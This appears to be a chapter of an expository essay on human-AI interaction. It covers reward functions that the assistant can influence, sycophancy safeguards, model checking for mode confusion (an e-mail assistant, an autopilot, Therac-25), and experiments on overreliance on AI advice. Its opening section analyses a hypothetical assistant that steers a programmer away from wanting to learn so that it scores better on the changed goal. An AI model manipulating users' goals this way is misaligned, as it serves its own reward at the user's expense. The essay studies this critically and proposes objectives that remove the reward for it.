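So far, we have treated the user's goal as something the assistant has to discover. If the assistant can also change that goal, "satisfy the user's goal" could mean satisfying either the original goal or the changed one.

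A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal model of decisions over time, has one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends it to a Dynamic Reward MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and T is the rule for moving between states, as in an assistance game. Θ contains the things the person might want, and each θ in Θ has its own reward function R_θ. The AI system's actions can influence which θ the person has, and an event can be good under one θ and bad under another.

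Suppose the programmer initially wants to understand environments. In step one, the assistant either encourages this or remarks that environments are tedious and best left to the assistant. The remark would make the programmer want only a quick fix. In step two, the assistant provides whatever the programmer now wants. The values below are invented.

| Plan | Value to someone who wants to understand | Value to someone who wants a quick fix |
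|---|---|---|
| Encourage, then teach | 8 | 3 |
| Discourage, then fix | 2 | 10 |

Teaching scores better than discouraging, by 8 to 2, when judged by what the programmer wanted at the start, but discouraging scores better, by 10 to 8, when judged by what the programmer wants when the help arrives. The assistant hasn't misread the programmer in either case. A more accurate user model would only make it better at predicting that the discouraging remark will work.

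The assistance game described earlier avoids this question by fixing the goal at the start. But always following the original goal causes problems too. If the programmer had begun by wanting a quick fix, the assistant would never teach, even if the programmer would have been glad afterwards of a short explanation. This approach would also serve the drug designers badly. The mathematics makes the choice explicit but can't determine whether the person's judgement before the change or after it should count.

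### How well the safeguards work

**Limits on what the assistant infers or uses** have some experimental support. Leaving out the profile avoids the 6.97-point increase, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend doing so for tasks that call for correction. A working assistant would have to decide when to leave it out, and they haven't tested a system that does this. A usable criterion from *PersistBench* (2026) is that stored beliefs shouldn't influence the answer when a good answer would be neutral, factual and independent of them. By this criterion, the profile shouldn't affect whether the assistant says the programmer's copy is damaged, though it could affect how much detail the explanation includes.

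Stopping an assistant from inferring something about a user is harder than deleting a note. Even without a profile, long conversations that revealed a person's character raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points.

**Inspection and deletion by the user** remain largely untested. Jain and colleagues propose displaying the memory profile, showing which details shaped each reply, and letting users choose how much the assistant personalises. In the closest evidence available, Bensal and colleagues compared simulated users who accepted a correction with others who resisted it. With Mem0, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas was 6.9% after users accepted the correction and 42.1% after they resisted. A user's own correction evidently reaches the memory, but someone who still believes the mistake has no reason to edit the entry. Inspection should therefore protect people better from wrong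 inferences than from flattery.

**Objectives that don't reward changing the user** have the least evidence, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how an objective's wording affects sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. Small models trained to satisfy such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The difference is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce one.

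None of these experiments tried an objective that withholds reward for changing what a user wants. Withholding it for every such change would also rule out useful assistants such as PUMA, which exists to help people change. A designer could instead ask users which changes they want help with, and give the assistant no reward for approval it gains through any others. The assistant would then get no reward for persuading the programmer to stop learning.

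## Checking a design for misunderstandings before anyone uses it

Before an assistant has any users, its designer can look for misunderstandings by describing the mental model that users will probably have. If the designer describes both this model and the assistant's real behaviour in the same notation, a program can search for a sequence of events after which the two differ.

The usual notation is a state machine, which has a list of states, a starting state and rules for how each event changes the state. A light switch is a state machine with two states and one event. Model checking is an automatic search of every state the machine can reach for any that break a condition set by the designer. If the program finds one, it prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of events that led there.

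Many of the misunderstandings designers look for involve modes. A mode is a setting that changes what an action does, and mode confusion occurs when the user is wrong about which mode the system is in.

### An e-mail assistant that stops asking

Suppose a hypothetical e-mail assistant drafts a message when the user requests one, then waits for the user to approve or discard it. After the third approval, it starts sending messages automatically without mentioning the change. The user's mental model doesn't include this switch and has only two states, "no draft waiting" and "draft waiting".

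The assistant has seven states. Before the switch, it has received zero, one or two approvals and may or may not have a draft waiting, which makes six states. The seventh is automatic sending. A joint state pairs one state of the assistant with one state of the mental model. The designer's condition is that a draft is waiting exactly when the user thinks one is. The search reaches eight joint states:

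| Event | Assistant's state | User's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 approvals, no draft | No draft waiting |
| 1. Request | 0 approvals, draft waiting | Draft waiting |
| 2. Approve | 1 approval, no draft | No draft waiting |
| 3. Request | 1 approval, draft waiting | Draft waiting |
| 4. Approve | 2 approvals, no draft | No draft waiting |
| 5. Request | 2 approvals, draft waiting | Draft waiting |
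| 6. Approve | Automatic sending, no draft | No draft waiting |
| 7. Request | Automatic sending, message already sent | Draft waiting |

In the last row, the user expects to check a draft, but the message has already been sent. No shorter sequence breaks the condition, because discarding a draft only leads back to the row above. The user was already wrong about the mode after event 6, but nothing had happened yet to reveal it. A tester could easily miss this fault, because the user can approve or discard each of the first three drafts, and only one of the eight possible sequences of seven events ends in a surprise.

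Suppose the designer adds a notice when automatic sending first starts, with a button labelled "Ask me first". The user now knows about both modes and expects the button to turn automatic sending off for good. But the program still counts approvals, and every approval from the third onward turns automatic sending on. A new search finds a counterexample with ten events. The user requests and approves three messages, presses the button, then requests and approves another. That approval silently restarts automatic sending, and the assistant sends the next message without asking.

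A better repair is to remove the count, so that only the user can change the mode. The designer then has to decide what happens if the user turns on automatic sending while a draft is waiting, because some users would expect the assistant to send the draft and others would expect it to keep waiting. Making the setting unavailable while a draft is waiting avoids this problem. The assistant and the user's mental model then have the same three states, and the search finds no disagreement.

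### The autopilot that forgot its altitude

In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, Rushby (2001) proposed using this kind of calculation to find places where an automated system departs from its operator's mental model. He gives a full example in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002), based on a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators.

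One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function so that the aircraft would stop climbing there. As the aircraft came close, the autopilot automatically entered a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and nothing remained to stop the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain stepped in. The only sign of danger on the display was a small window that changed from "ALT" to blank.

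Rushby assumed a simple mental model, in which the capture function stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. He described the autopilot with just two variables, one for which of four modes controlled the climb and one for whether capture was armed. A program called Murφ found the fault in 0.24 seconds. In its counterexample, the pilot arms capture, the aircraft gets near the altitude, and the pilot then selects a rate of climb.

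Leveson and Palmer had already found this fault when they examined a formal description by hand, and they had suggested a repair. When Rushby applied their repair, Murφ found that telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude would now disarm capture, which the pilot would not expect. He undid that part of the repair, and Murφ then found that if a pilot pressed the capture button again during levelling off, expecting to cancel the capture, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the button inactive during levelling off, and Murφ then searched all seven reachable states without finding an error.

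The first of these results is weak evidence that model checking would have caught the fault in advance, because Rushby knew where to look when he chose what to describe. The faults in the repaired design are better evidence, because Leveson and Palmer had not reported them, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals. Rushby also says he doesn't know how accurately his description matches the real autopilot.

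His description even allows events in physically impossible orders, such as reaching the altitude and then approaching it. This makes the description shorter. The program still searches every real sequence, so if it finds no surprise, no real sequence leads to one. But some of the counterexamples it finds could never happen, and the designer then has to add detail to rule them out.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can reverse the pilot's belief about the capture function at any time. As expected, Murφ found many errors. Rushby then added a light that shows whether capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With both changes, none of the pilot's actions had an unexpected result.

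A similar change would help the e-mail user. Someone who turned on automatic sending last week may have forgotten, but a button that reads "Write and send" instead of "Write draft" would remind them before each request. The search can show that the label is enough for users who read it, but it can't show how many users will read it.

### When the operator cannot know

Sometimes the display leaves out something that the operator needs to know and cannot work out by reasoning. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) analyses one example, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In two of these accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then edited it so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine treated the patient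 according to the old ones.

Moses and Shamo use a definition of knowledge from logic:

the operator knows φ ⇔ φ is true in every situation in which she would have the same information

The analysis compares two histories in which the operator does the same things and sees the same screen, but the machine processes her edit before treatment starts in only the first. "The machine is ready" is true only in that history, and she can't tell the two apart, so she doesn't know it in either.

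This definition assumes a perfect reasoner, who draws every conclusion that follows from the available information. Real operators can't do that, so Moses and Shamo also define a more limited kind of knowledge. It includes what the display shows, what the operator can tell from it at a glance, and whatever follows in one round of reasoning from rules she has learned. They require this knowledge to be sound, meaning that everything she concludes is true, and adequate, meaning that she also recognises every unacceptable state of the machine.

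Moses and Shamo prove that if the limited knowledge is sound, a perfect reasoner with the same information would know everything the operator knows. Since a perfect reasoner couldn't tell the two histories apart, the operator can't either. A rule that made her suspicious in both histories would catch the dangerous one but be false in the safe one. They conclude that the designer has to change the machine so that it shows "ready" only after it has processed the edits. They prove that this change makes the operator's knowledge sound and adequate.

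The proof depends on what counts as the operator's information. In reality, the fault depended on how fast she edited, so an operator who knew about it could have slowed down. The model leaves out timing, which makes the problem look slightly more hopeless than it was. I would still prefer the new display to a warning in the manual, which a busy operator might forget.

The original e-mail assistant is different because a user who knew the rule could count their own approvals. But the user would have to remember the count, which the assistant could display.

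### Giving the user full control

The searches for faults in the autopilot and the e-mail assistant each tested a condition that somebody wrote for that product. Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, define a requirement that applies to any product described as a state machine. They distinguish commands, which the user gives, from observations, which are things the system does by itself that the user can notice. A mental model gives the user full control if two conditions hold after every sequence of events that is possible in both the system and the mental model:

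- commands in the mental model = commands available in the system;
- observations possible in the system ⊆ observations in the mental model.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The user must therefore expect every observation that occurs, but may also expect some that never do. The original e-mail assistant fails this test after the seventh event, when the user expects to be able to approve or discard a draft but can do neither.

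Combéfis and Pecheur illustrate the requirement with a large vehicle's gearbox that has low, medium and high ranges. The gearbox changes gear within each range automatically, and the driver changes range with a lever. Pushing the lever up from the low range normally selects the medium range, but selects the high range if the gearbox has reached the third low gear. A driver who thinks only in terms of three ranges can't predict which range the lever will select. The smallest mental model that gives full control has five states, because the driver has to track the three low gears separately.

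Their program finds this smallest mental model by merging states of the system that the user never needs to tell apart. The number of states left gives designers a rough measure of how much users must remember. For the original e-mail assistant, the smallest model keeps all seven states, because the user would have to count approvals. After the final repair, it has three.

For an air conditioner with 154 states, the program produced a mental model with 27. Users needed to know the current temperature setting because the "up" and "down" buttons became unavailable at the ends of the range. Combéfis and Pecheur point out that a much smaller mental model would be enough if the designer described pressing the buttons at those limits as allowed but without effect. They treat knowing the current mode as a separate requirement from full control, because a mental model can provide either one without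 the other.

*State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) applies the method to something closer to a real product, a partial model of a Boeing 777 autopilot made up of 38 tables of rules. The whole model was too large to check, so the researchers simplified the data and checked only parts of the model. One part had 7,680 states, but its smallest full-control mental model had only 25. In the rules for airspeed, the program found a potential mode confusion, which the researchers traced by hand to the rules responsible. They don't connect it with any known incident, so it could be a real discovery or just a flaw in the prototype.

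The user has to learn even a small mental model. Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis note in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* that full control describes what a perfect operator would understand but not how anyone would learn it. They study how to divide the teaching into steps.

### Mistakes by users who understand the system

People also make mistakes with systems they understand well. *A Note on Formal User Modelling in User Interface Design* takes a familiar example from work by Curzon and Blandford, in which a bank customer takes the cash from a machine and leaves the card behind. This is a post-completion error, in which someone achieves their main goal but doesn't carry out a remaining step.

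In *Justifying Usability Design Rules Based on a Formal Cognitive Model*, Curzon and Blandford use assumptions about how people think to justify rules for designers. In the cash-machine case, the relevant assumption is that people may stop once they have what they came for. A user who does this can leave the card behind if the machine hands over the cash first, but the same behaviour does no harm if the card comes first. The designer doesn't have to list this error in advance, because it follows from the assumption.

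The e-mail assistant is vulnerable to the same error even after the final repair. Someone might turn on automatic sending for a batch of invitations and forget to turn it off afterwards. The designer could make automatic sending turn off after the batch. A user who didn't expect that would find a draft waiting for approval, which is much less serious than an unwanted message.

Askarpour (2020) reports in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* that Curzon and Blandford used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a design that follows suitable rules doesn't allow the errors in their model of the user. Askarpour objects that this ignores realistic situations in which people make errors anyway. The objection is fair to the extent that the proof covers only errors that follow from its assumptions. For example, it doesn't cover a customer who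 leaves a card behind because the phone rang.

The alternative is to add errors to the model directly. Researchers have listed simple ones, such as leaving out a step, repeating it or doing it too late. Askarpour and colleagues added such errors to a model of a person working beside a robot, then checked whether the person remained physically safe. With this approach, the designer doesn't need to explain why someone makes a mistake, but unless the designer adds probabilities, very unlikely mistakes are treated the same as common ones.

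Askarpour says that verification programs can't directly use cognitive architectures such as ACT-R or Soar. Someone first has to translate the architecture into a suitable formal language and simplify it heavily, and the result tends to work for only one application.

### Whose mental model?

Designers can't directly observe a user's mental model. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, observe that engineers can describe machines because they design them, but that people are considerably harder to model. Rushby argues that designers don't need an accurate model of any particular person to find error-prone designs. It is enough to test a design against expectations that users might plausibly have, such as those the training materials would suggest.

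This is a good reply when the search finds a fault. If a reasonable reading of the help page leads to an unexpected message, the designer should fix it without first checking how many users read the page that way. The reply is weaker when the search finds nothing, because another equally reasonable mental model might still fail.

Designers can reduce this risk by testing several mental models. One might come from the instructions, another from a competing product, and a third from the instructions without the rarely used parts, which people tend to forget. Rushby suggests checking the mental model of pilots trained on one Airbus against another Airbus to find what their retraining should cover. For the e-mail assistant, an obvious model to test is that of a user whose previous assistant never sent anything without approval.

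Two people may also use the same system. Cerone and Zhangeldinov say that formal work on human-computer interaction tends to consider one user and one system, and neglects how users affect one another through connected computers. Suppose two colleagues share the original e-mail assistant. One approves two messages and the other approves a third, so the next request from either of them triggers automatic sending. Neither could predict this by counting only their own approvals.

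Adding users and settings makes the search much larger. Every independent on-off setting doubles the number of possible states, so 30 settings give more than a billion. Rushby reported in 2002 that programs routinely searched tens of millions of states, and often vastly more with methods that represent many states at once. But the Boeing model shows that realistic products can still be too large to search. The usual solution is to leave out details that don't affect the question. Rushby, for example, needed to know whether the aircraft was near its target, but not its exact altitude.

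Simulation can cover some of what model checking leaves out, but it tries only some of the possible sequences. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined the two methods in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* to look for automation surprises early in the design process.

### Assistants built on language models

These cases all involved machines with fixed rules rather than language models, so they don't show that model checking would work for an AI agent. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers and on everything in the conversation, so nobody can write it down as a short list of states.

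Designers still have good reason to check part of an agent. Ordinary software around the language model often determines whether the agent can send a message, delete a file or run a command. This software may have only a few modes and permissions, which a designer can describe as a state machine. The designer can then assume that the language model might propose any action at any time, the same kind of looseness that Rushby allowed in the autopilot. If no proposal leads to a surprise in the state machine, none will in the product, provided that the software enforces the permissions exactly as described.

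For example, suppose a coding agent asks to run a command and the user presses "Always allow". The user thinks this applies only to the current project, but the software applies it everywhere. The search would produce a counterexample with four events: the agent proposes the command, the user presses the button, the user opens a different project, and the agent runs the command there without asking. The earlier misunderstanding about the .gitignore file would be easier to find, because the system's behavior differs from the user's mental model as soon as the agent reads a listed file.

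The method is less useful when the language model itself decides whether to ask. Suppose an assistant is instructed to check with the user before cancelling an important meeting. If no software enforces this, the designer has to assume that the assistant may cancel any meeting without checking. The search will then immediately find a case that surprises a user who relies on the instruction. This correctly shows that the surrounding software doesn't prevent the mistake, but not how often the assistant would make it. The designer could require approval for every cancellation, but that would interrupt the user more often.

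Checking modes and permissions also leaves out the content the user approves. A user can know that a draft is waiting, read it, and still approve it with a serious error in it.

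## Measuring and predicting misplaced trust

A user who approves a draft with a serious error has relied on the assistant too much in that case. An overall acceptance rate doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 100 answers, 80 of them right, and each accepts 82 (the numbers are invented).

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
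| Ana | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 82 |
| Ben | 66 of 80 (82.5%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 82 |

Ana can usually tell right answers from wrong ones. Ben accepts both about equally often, so any checking he does isn't working. We can see this difference only by measuring their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

Both rates are hard to measure. A good assistant rarely gives wrong advice, so researchers usually have to plant errors, in tasks where the errors do no damage. Also, a user who agrees with the assistant may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers can record the user's answer before showing the advice, though people may then defend an answer they have already given. Researchers can instead compare people who have the assistant with similar people who don't.

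### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in an AI assistant's answers to puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

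People opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Some of them would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway, so the 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence. The comparison with people who worked alone is more informative:

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
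| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

These averages include puzzles for which people left the chat closed. Together with the acceptance rates, the averages imply that people solved about 45% of those puzzles, a similar share to people with no assistant. When people read wrong advice, they solved at most 20% of the puzzles. Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

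In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). Since both rates improved, these participants were better at judging the advice, not just more suspicious of it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Even with both, participants solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% of those they attempted without it.

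Hurrying people had a less clear effect. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, participants followed 67.4% of right advice and 72.3% of wrong advice. Without the limit, they followed 80.3% and 74.6%. The time limit appeared to remove their ability to tell right advice from wrong, but the change was not statistically significant.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A user who isn't sure can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could consult an AI model, and everyone could leave a question unanswered. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table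 shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | People | No money at stake: without AI → with AI | Money at stake: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3, with a reminder of the payments at every question | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4, with AI advice always on display | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

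The researchers chose these questions because the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly, though every one tested got the hardest question wrong. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often assistants give it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, people's reliance on it can't have been sensible delegation. This goes too far, because the participants didn't know how the researchers had picked the questions. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In the second experiment, people with AI were on average 73.5% confident when money was at stake, so they were wrong to believe the advice, but answering was reasonable given that belief.

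A good assistant would also reduce "I don't know" answers, so the drop in correct answers is a clearer sign of harm. When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers that they would have reached alone. A team testing its own assistant should offer "I don't know" as an option and count separately how often people choose it when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

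### Learning from a track record

Those experiments gave people little time to find out how good the assistant was. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated conversations. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on the model.

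| | After always-right advice | After always-wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| People did not learn the correct answer | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

Without feedback, people didn't learn to distrust an assistant that was always wrong. Jones and colleagues don't treat the gap between 38% and 48% as a real difference. Trust tended to start high and fall when people saw errors, so the assistant didn't need a good record for people to start relying on it. In a further experiment, people relied more on language models than on human advisers (83% against 65%).

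Feedback didn't fully protect them either. In the first experiment, when an assistant with a perfect record argued for a false answer, it moved people's confidence towards that answer by an estimated 46 points. This was about the same as its overall effect, although only 24 people were in that situation. A good record is a reason to trust an assistant in general, but it doesn't help users recognise the next error.

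The researchers had chosen questions that people find difficult. An earlier group averaged 47% on them, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. The programmer with the missing package can test the advice by running the program, which either works or stops with the same error. But the users in AM-BENCH whose agents broke an unstated constraint would get no such feedback, because the finished work looked fine.

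### Trust as a belief about the assistant

To predict misplaced trust before running an experiment, a designer needs a formal model of the user. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, build one on the idea that a user is unsure how the assistant works. The user has several possible models M of the assistant, and gives each one a probability. Trust increases with the user's estimate of the chance that the assistant will do a job to some required standard:

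P(success) = Σ P(success | M) × P(M)

Trust is appropriate when this estimate equals the assistant's real chance of success. Whether the user relies on the assistant also depends on the stakes. The user accepts its work if

P(success) × gain − (1 − P(success)) × loss > −(cost of refusing)

This resembles Horvitz's rule for when an assistant should act, but here the user makes the calculation.

For example, suppose a programmer thinks there is a 60% chance that a coding assistant checks which environment is active before it installs anything. The programmer expects a repair to work 95% of the time if it does and 50% if it doesn't, so P(success) is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. If a working repair is worth 1, a failed one −3 and refusing −0.2, the programmer should accept whenever P(success) is above 0.70. If the assistant never checks, the true P(success) is 0.50, and the programmer is accepting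 repairs that they should refuse.

One visible failure would correct this. By Bayes' rule, the programmer's probability that the assistant checks the environment would fall from 60% to 13%, and P(success) would fall to 0.56, so the programmer would stop accepting the assistant's repairs. The framework explains why feedback mattered so much to the participants in the study by Jones and colleagues, since someone who never learns that a repair failed has no reason to revise the estimate.

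Zahedi and colleagues tested the framework on 123 people, who filled in a questionnaire about trust before and after watching a video of a robot. As predicted, good performances raised trust in every scenario, but bad ones had mixed effects. Trust fell sharply when the robot couldn't lift a heavy block, but the fall was not significant when it helped the wrong person win a contest. Trust rose when the robot moved two red blocks to reach a purple one underneath, although it could have taken another purple block directly. The researchers suggest that people cared more about the robot's success than about its awkward method. The study measured the trust people reported, not whether they relied on the robot during a task.

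Trust can also meet the definition of appropriate without helping the user spot wrong answers. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and the user knows this, the user's trust is appropriate for answers in general. But when the stakes are moderate, the user will accept every answer, including the wrong ones. To do better, the user has to combine the advice with other evidence about the particular question.

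### Counting the same evidence twice

A group based mainly at MIT models this step. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of AI help into two parts:

benefit of AI help = value of the AI's information − penalty for using it badly

The value is how much the person's expected loss would fall, compared with using only what they already knew, if they made the best possible use of the information. The penalty is how much worse they do in practice than with that best possible use. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would have been better off without the AI.

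An accurate AI can have little value in this sense if it mostly repeats what the person already knows. Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Correlation neglect means treating two pieces of advice as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes the key test results into account.

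Log-odds make the error easy to see. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means a probability of 50%, and positive numbers mean that something is more likely than not. The weights of independent pieces of evidence can be added together. Suppose a programmer wonders whether a package is missing. The error message is evidence that it is (+1), but the programmer remembers installing it last week, which is evidence that it isn't (−1.5). The assistant has seen only the error message, so it says the package is probably missing.

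| | Error message | Memory | Assistant's advice | Total | Probability that the package is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | +1 | −1.5 | – | −0.5 | 38% |
| Programmer treats the advice as new evidence | +1 | −1.5 | +1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Programmer recognises the overlap | +1 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |

The programmer reverses the decision with no new evidence by counting the error message twice. Both the programmer and the assistant have interpreted the message correctly.

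Double counting does less damage when the assistant knows something new. If it had also found the package in a list of installed software (−2), its total would be −1. The programmer would add this to −0.5 and get −1.5, when the correct total is −2.5. The programmer would estimate the probability at 18% instead of 8%, but would make the right decision.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model by adding trust, which they define as a number that multiplies the weight of the AI's evidence. It isn't a belief about the AI, as it is for Zahedi and colleagues. A person who ignores overlap completely decides by the sign of

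own log-odds + trust × AI's log-odds

A trust of 1 means giving the AI's evidence full weight. In the example, the total is −0.5 + trust, so the programmer changes the decision only if trust is above 0.5. Trusting the AI too little can therefore protect someone who double-counts.

### When help makes decisions worse

From these assumptions, Kong and colleagues work out whether the person, the AI or the two together will be most accurate. They measure the amount of evidence each has by its capability, written τ. Someone working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76%. For a person who ignores overlap completely, with trust *t* and overlap λ, there are two thresholds:

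- the pair does at least as well as the person alone if τ_AI / τ_person ≥ (t + 2λ − 2) / t;
- the AI alone does better than the pair if τ_AI / τ_person > [2t − 1 + √((2t − 1)² + 8tλ)] / (4tλ).

The table applies the formulas to a few cases. The last three columns give the AI's capability as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Trust | Person alone is best | Pair is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
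| 0.3 | 1 | Never | Below 2.37 | Above 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Never | Below 1.62 | Above 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | Below 1.41 | Above 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1 | Below 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.07 | Above 1.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Below 0.60 | 0.60 to 1.05 | Above 1.05 |

As overlap grows, the range in which the pair is best shrinks from both ends. With complete overlap, that range disappears, apart from a tie when the person and the AI are equally capable. Lower trust reduces the range in which the AI does harm, but also makes the AI alone overtake the pair sooner. If the person combined the evidence perfectly, the pair would never be less accurate than either member alone.

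A more capable AI doesn't necessarily have less overlap with what the person already knows. If it gathers more evidence at random from a fixed pool, the expected share that the person already has stays the same. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend training an AI to supply what people miss, and withholding its advice where the model predicts harm.

But the predicted harm from double counting is small. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone, and an AI is right 66% of the time and has no information that the person lacks. If the person gives the AI's evidence full weight, the formulas predict that the person's accuracy will fall to just under 75%. Serious damage would take much more trust. At three times full weight, accuracy would fall to 72%.

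This loss is much smaller than the one Shaw and Nave found, but the two aren't directly comparable because the formulas average over an AI's right and wrong answers, while their figure covers only the wrong ones. Correlation neglect also doesn't explain why their participants accepted an obvious wrong answer so readily, since people can do that without double-counting anything.

### The test on ChatBench

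Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person had help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The analysis used 2,199 cases from 315 people who had first answered alone and said how confident they were.

AI help raised people's accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. People with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%. People with Llama reached 79.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from Llama's own 78.7%. On average, people gave the AI's information only 28.5% of the ideal weight.

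The researchers used a simulation to estimate how much better-calibrated trust would improve accuracy. Whenever a person and the AI disagreed, a program chose the answer more likely to be right, based on the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. It chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while people had done so in 70%. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. The paper's abstract describes the gain with Llama as almost nothing, but the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than people. Kong and colleagues suggest that people did better because they could judge Llama's reasoning on each question, which the program didn't have.

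The program also had information that the people lacked. To measure GPT-4o's accuracy on each question, the researchers compared up to 50 of its answers with the correct one. A person who sees a single answer can't know whether GPT-4o gets that question right every time or only half the time. Some of the measured undertrust may therefore be reasonable ignorance. To achieve the 2.6 points, an interface would have to give users a reliable sign of which answers to trust, not just tell them to trust the AI more.

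ChatBench is also poorly suited to detecting harm from double counting. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, while the formulas predict harm at a trust of 0.285 only when overlap is above 0.86. The data rule out the assumption that people ignore overlap completely, but they can't show how well people allow for it. The researchers used the measured accuracies to decide which case each AI belonged to, so the test didn't check the thresholds themselves. The test provides good evidence that people could have gained more from GPT-4o, but little evidence about the effect that gives the theory its name.

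### Accepting too much and using too little

The ChatBench result seems to contradict the experiments in which people accepted so much wrong advice, partly because the weight people give an AI's evidence and how often they accept its answers are separate measures. People can follow an AI in most disagreements and still use too little of its information. Suppose a person's own evidence against an answer is −1 and the AI's evidence for it is +4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. Even at a weight of 0.285, the AI's evidence contributes +1.14, so the person switches to its answer. If the AI's evidence were +3 (95%), it would contribute only +0.86, and the person would wrongly keep their own answer.

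The AI systems also differed in how often they were right. On ChatBench, Llama was right about 79% of the time and GPT-4o about 88%. Someone who accepted every answer would have done about as well as people did with Llama, and better than they did with GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave set up their assistant to be wrong about half the time, and the AI was almost always wrong on the film questions. The same willingness to accept advice would therefore look sensible on ChatBench and gullible in the film study.

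The procedure may also matter, because people on ChatBench answered before seeing the AI's answer, whereas those in the puzzle and film experiments could read the advice first. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, which is close to the weight on ChatBench. But Jones and colleagues also asked for an answer first, and their participants were still easily persuaded, so the procedure can't be the whole explanation.

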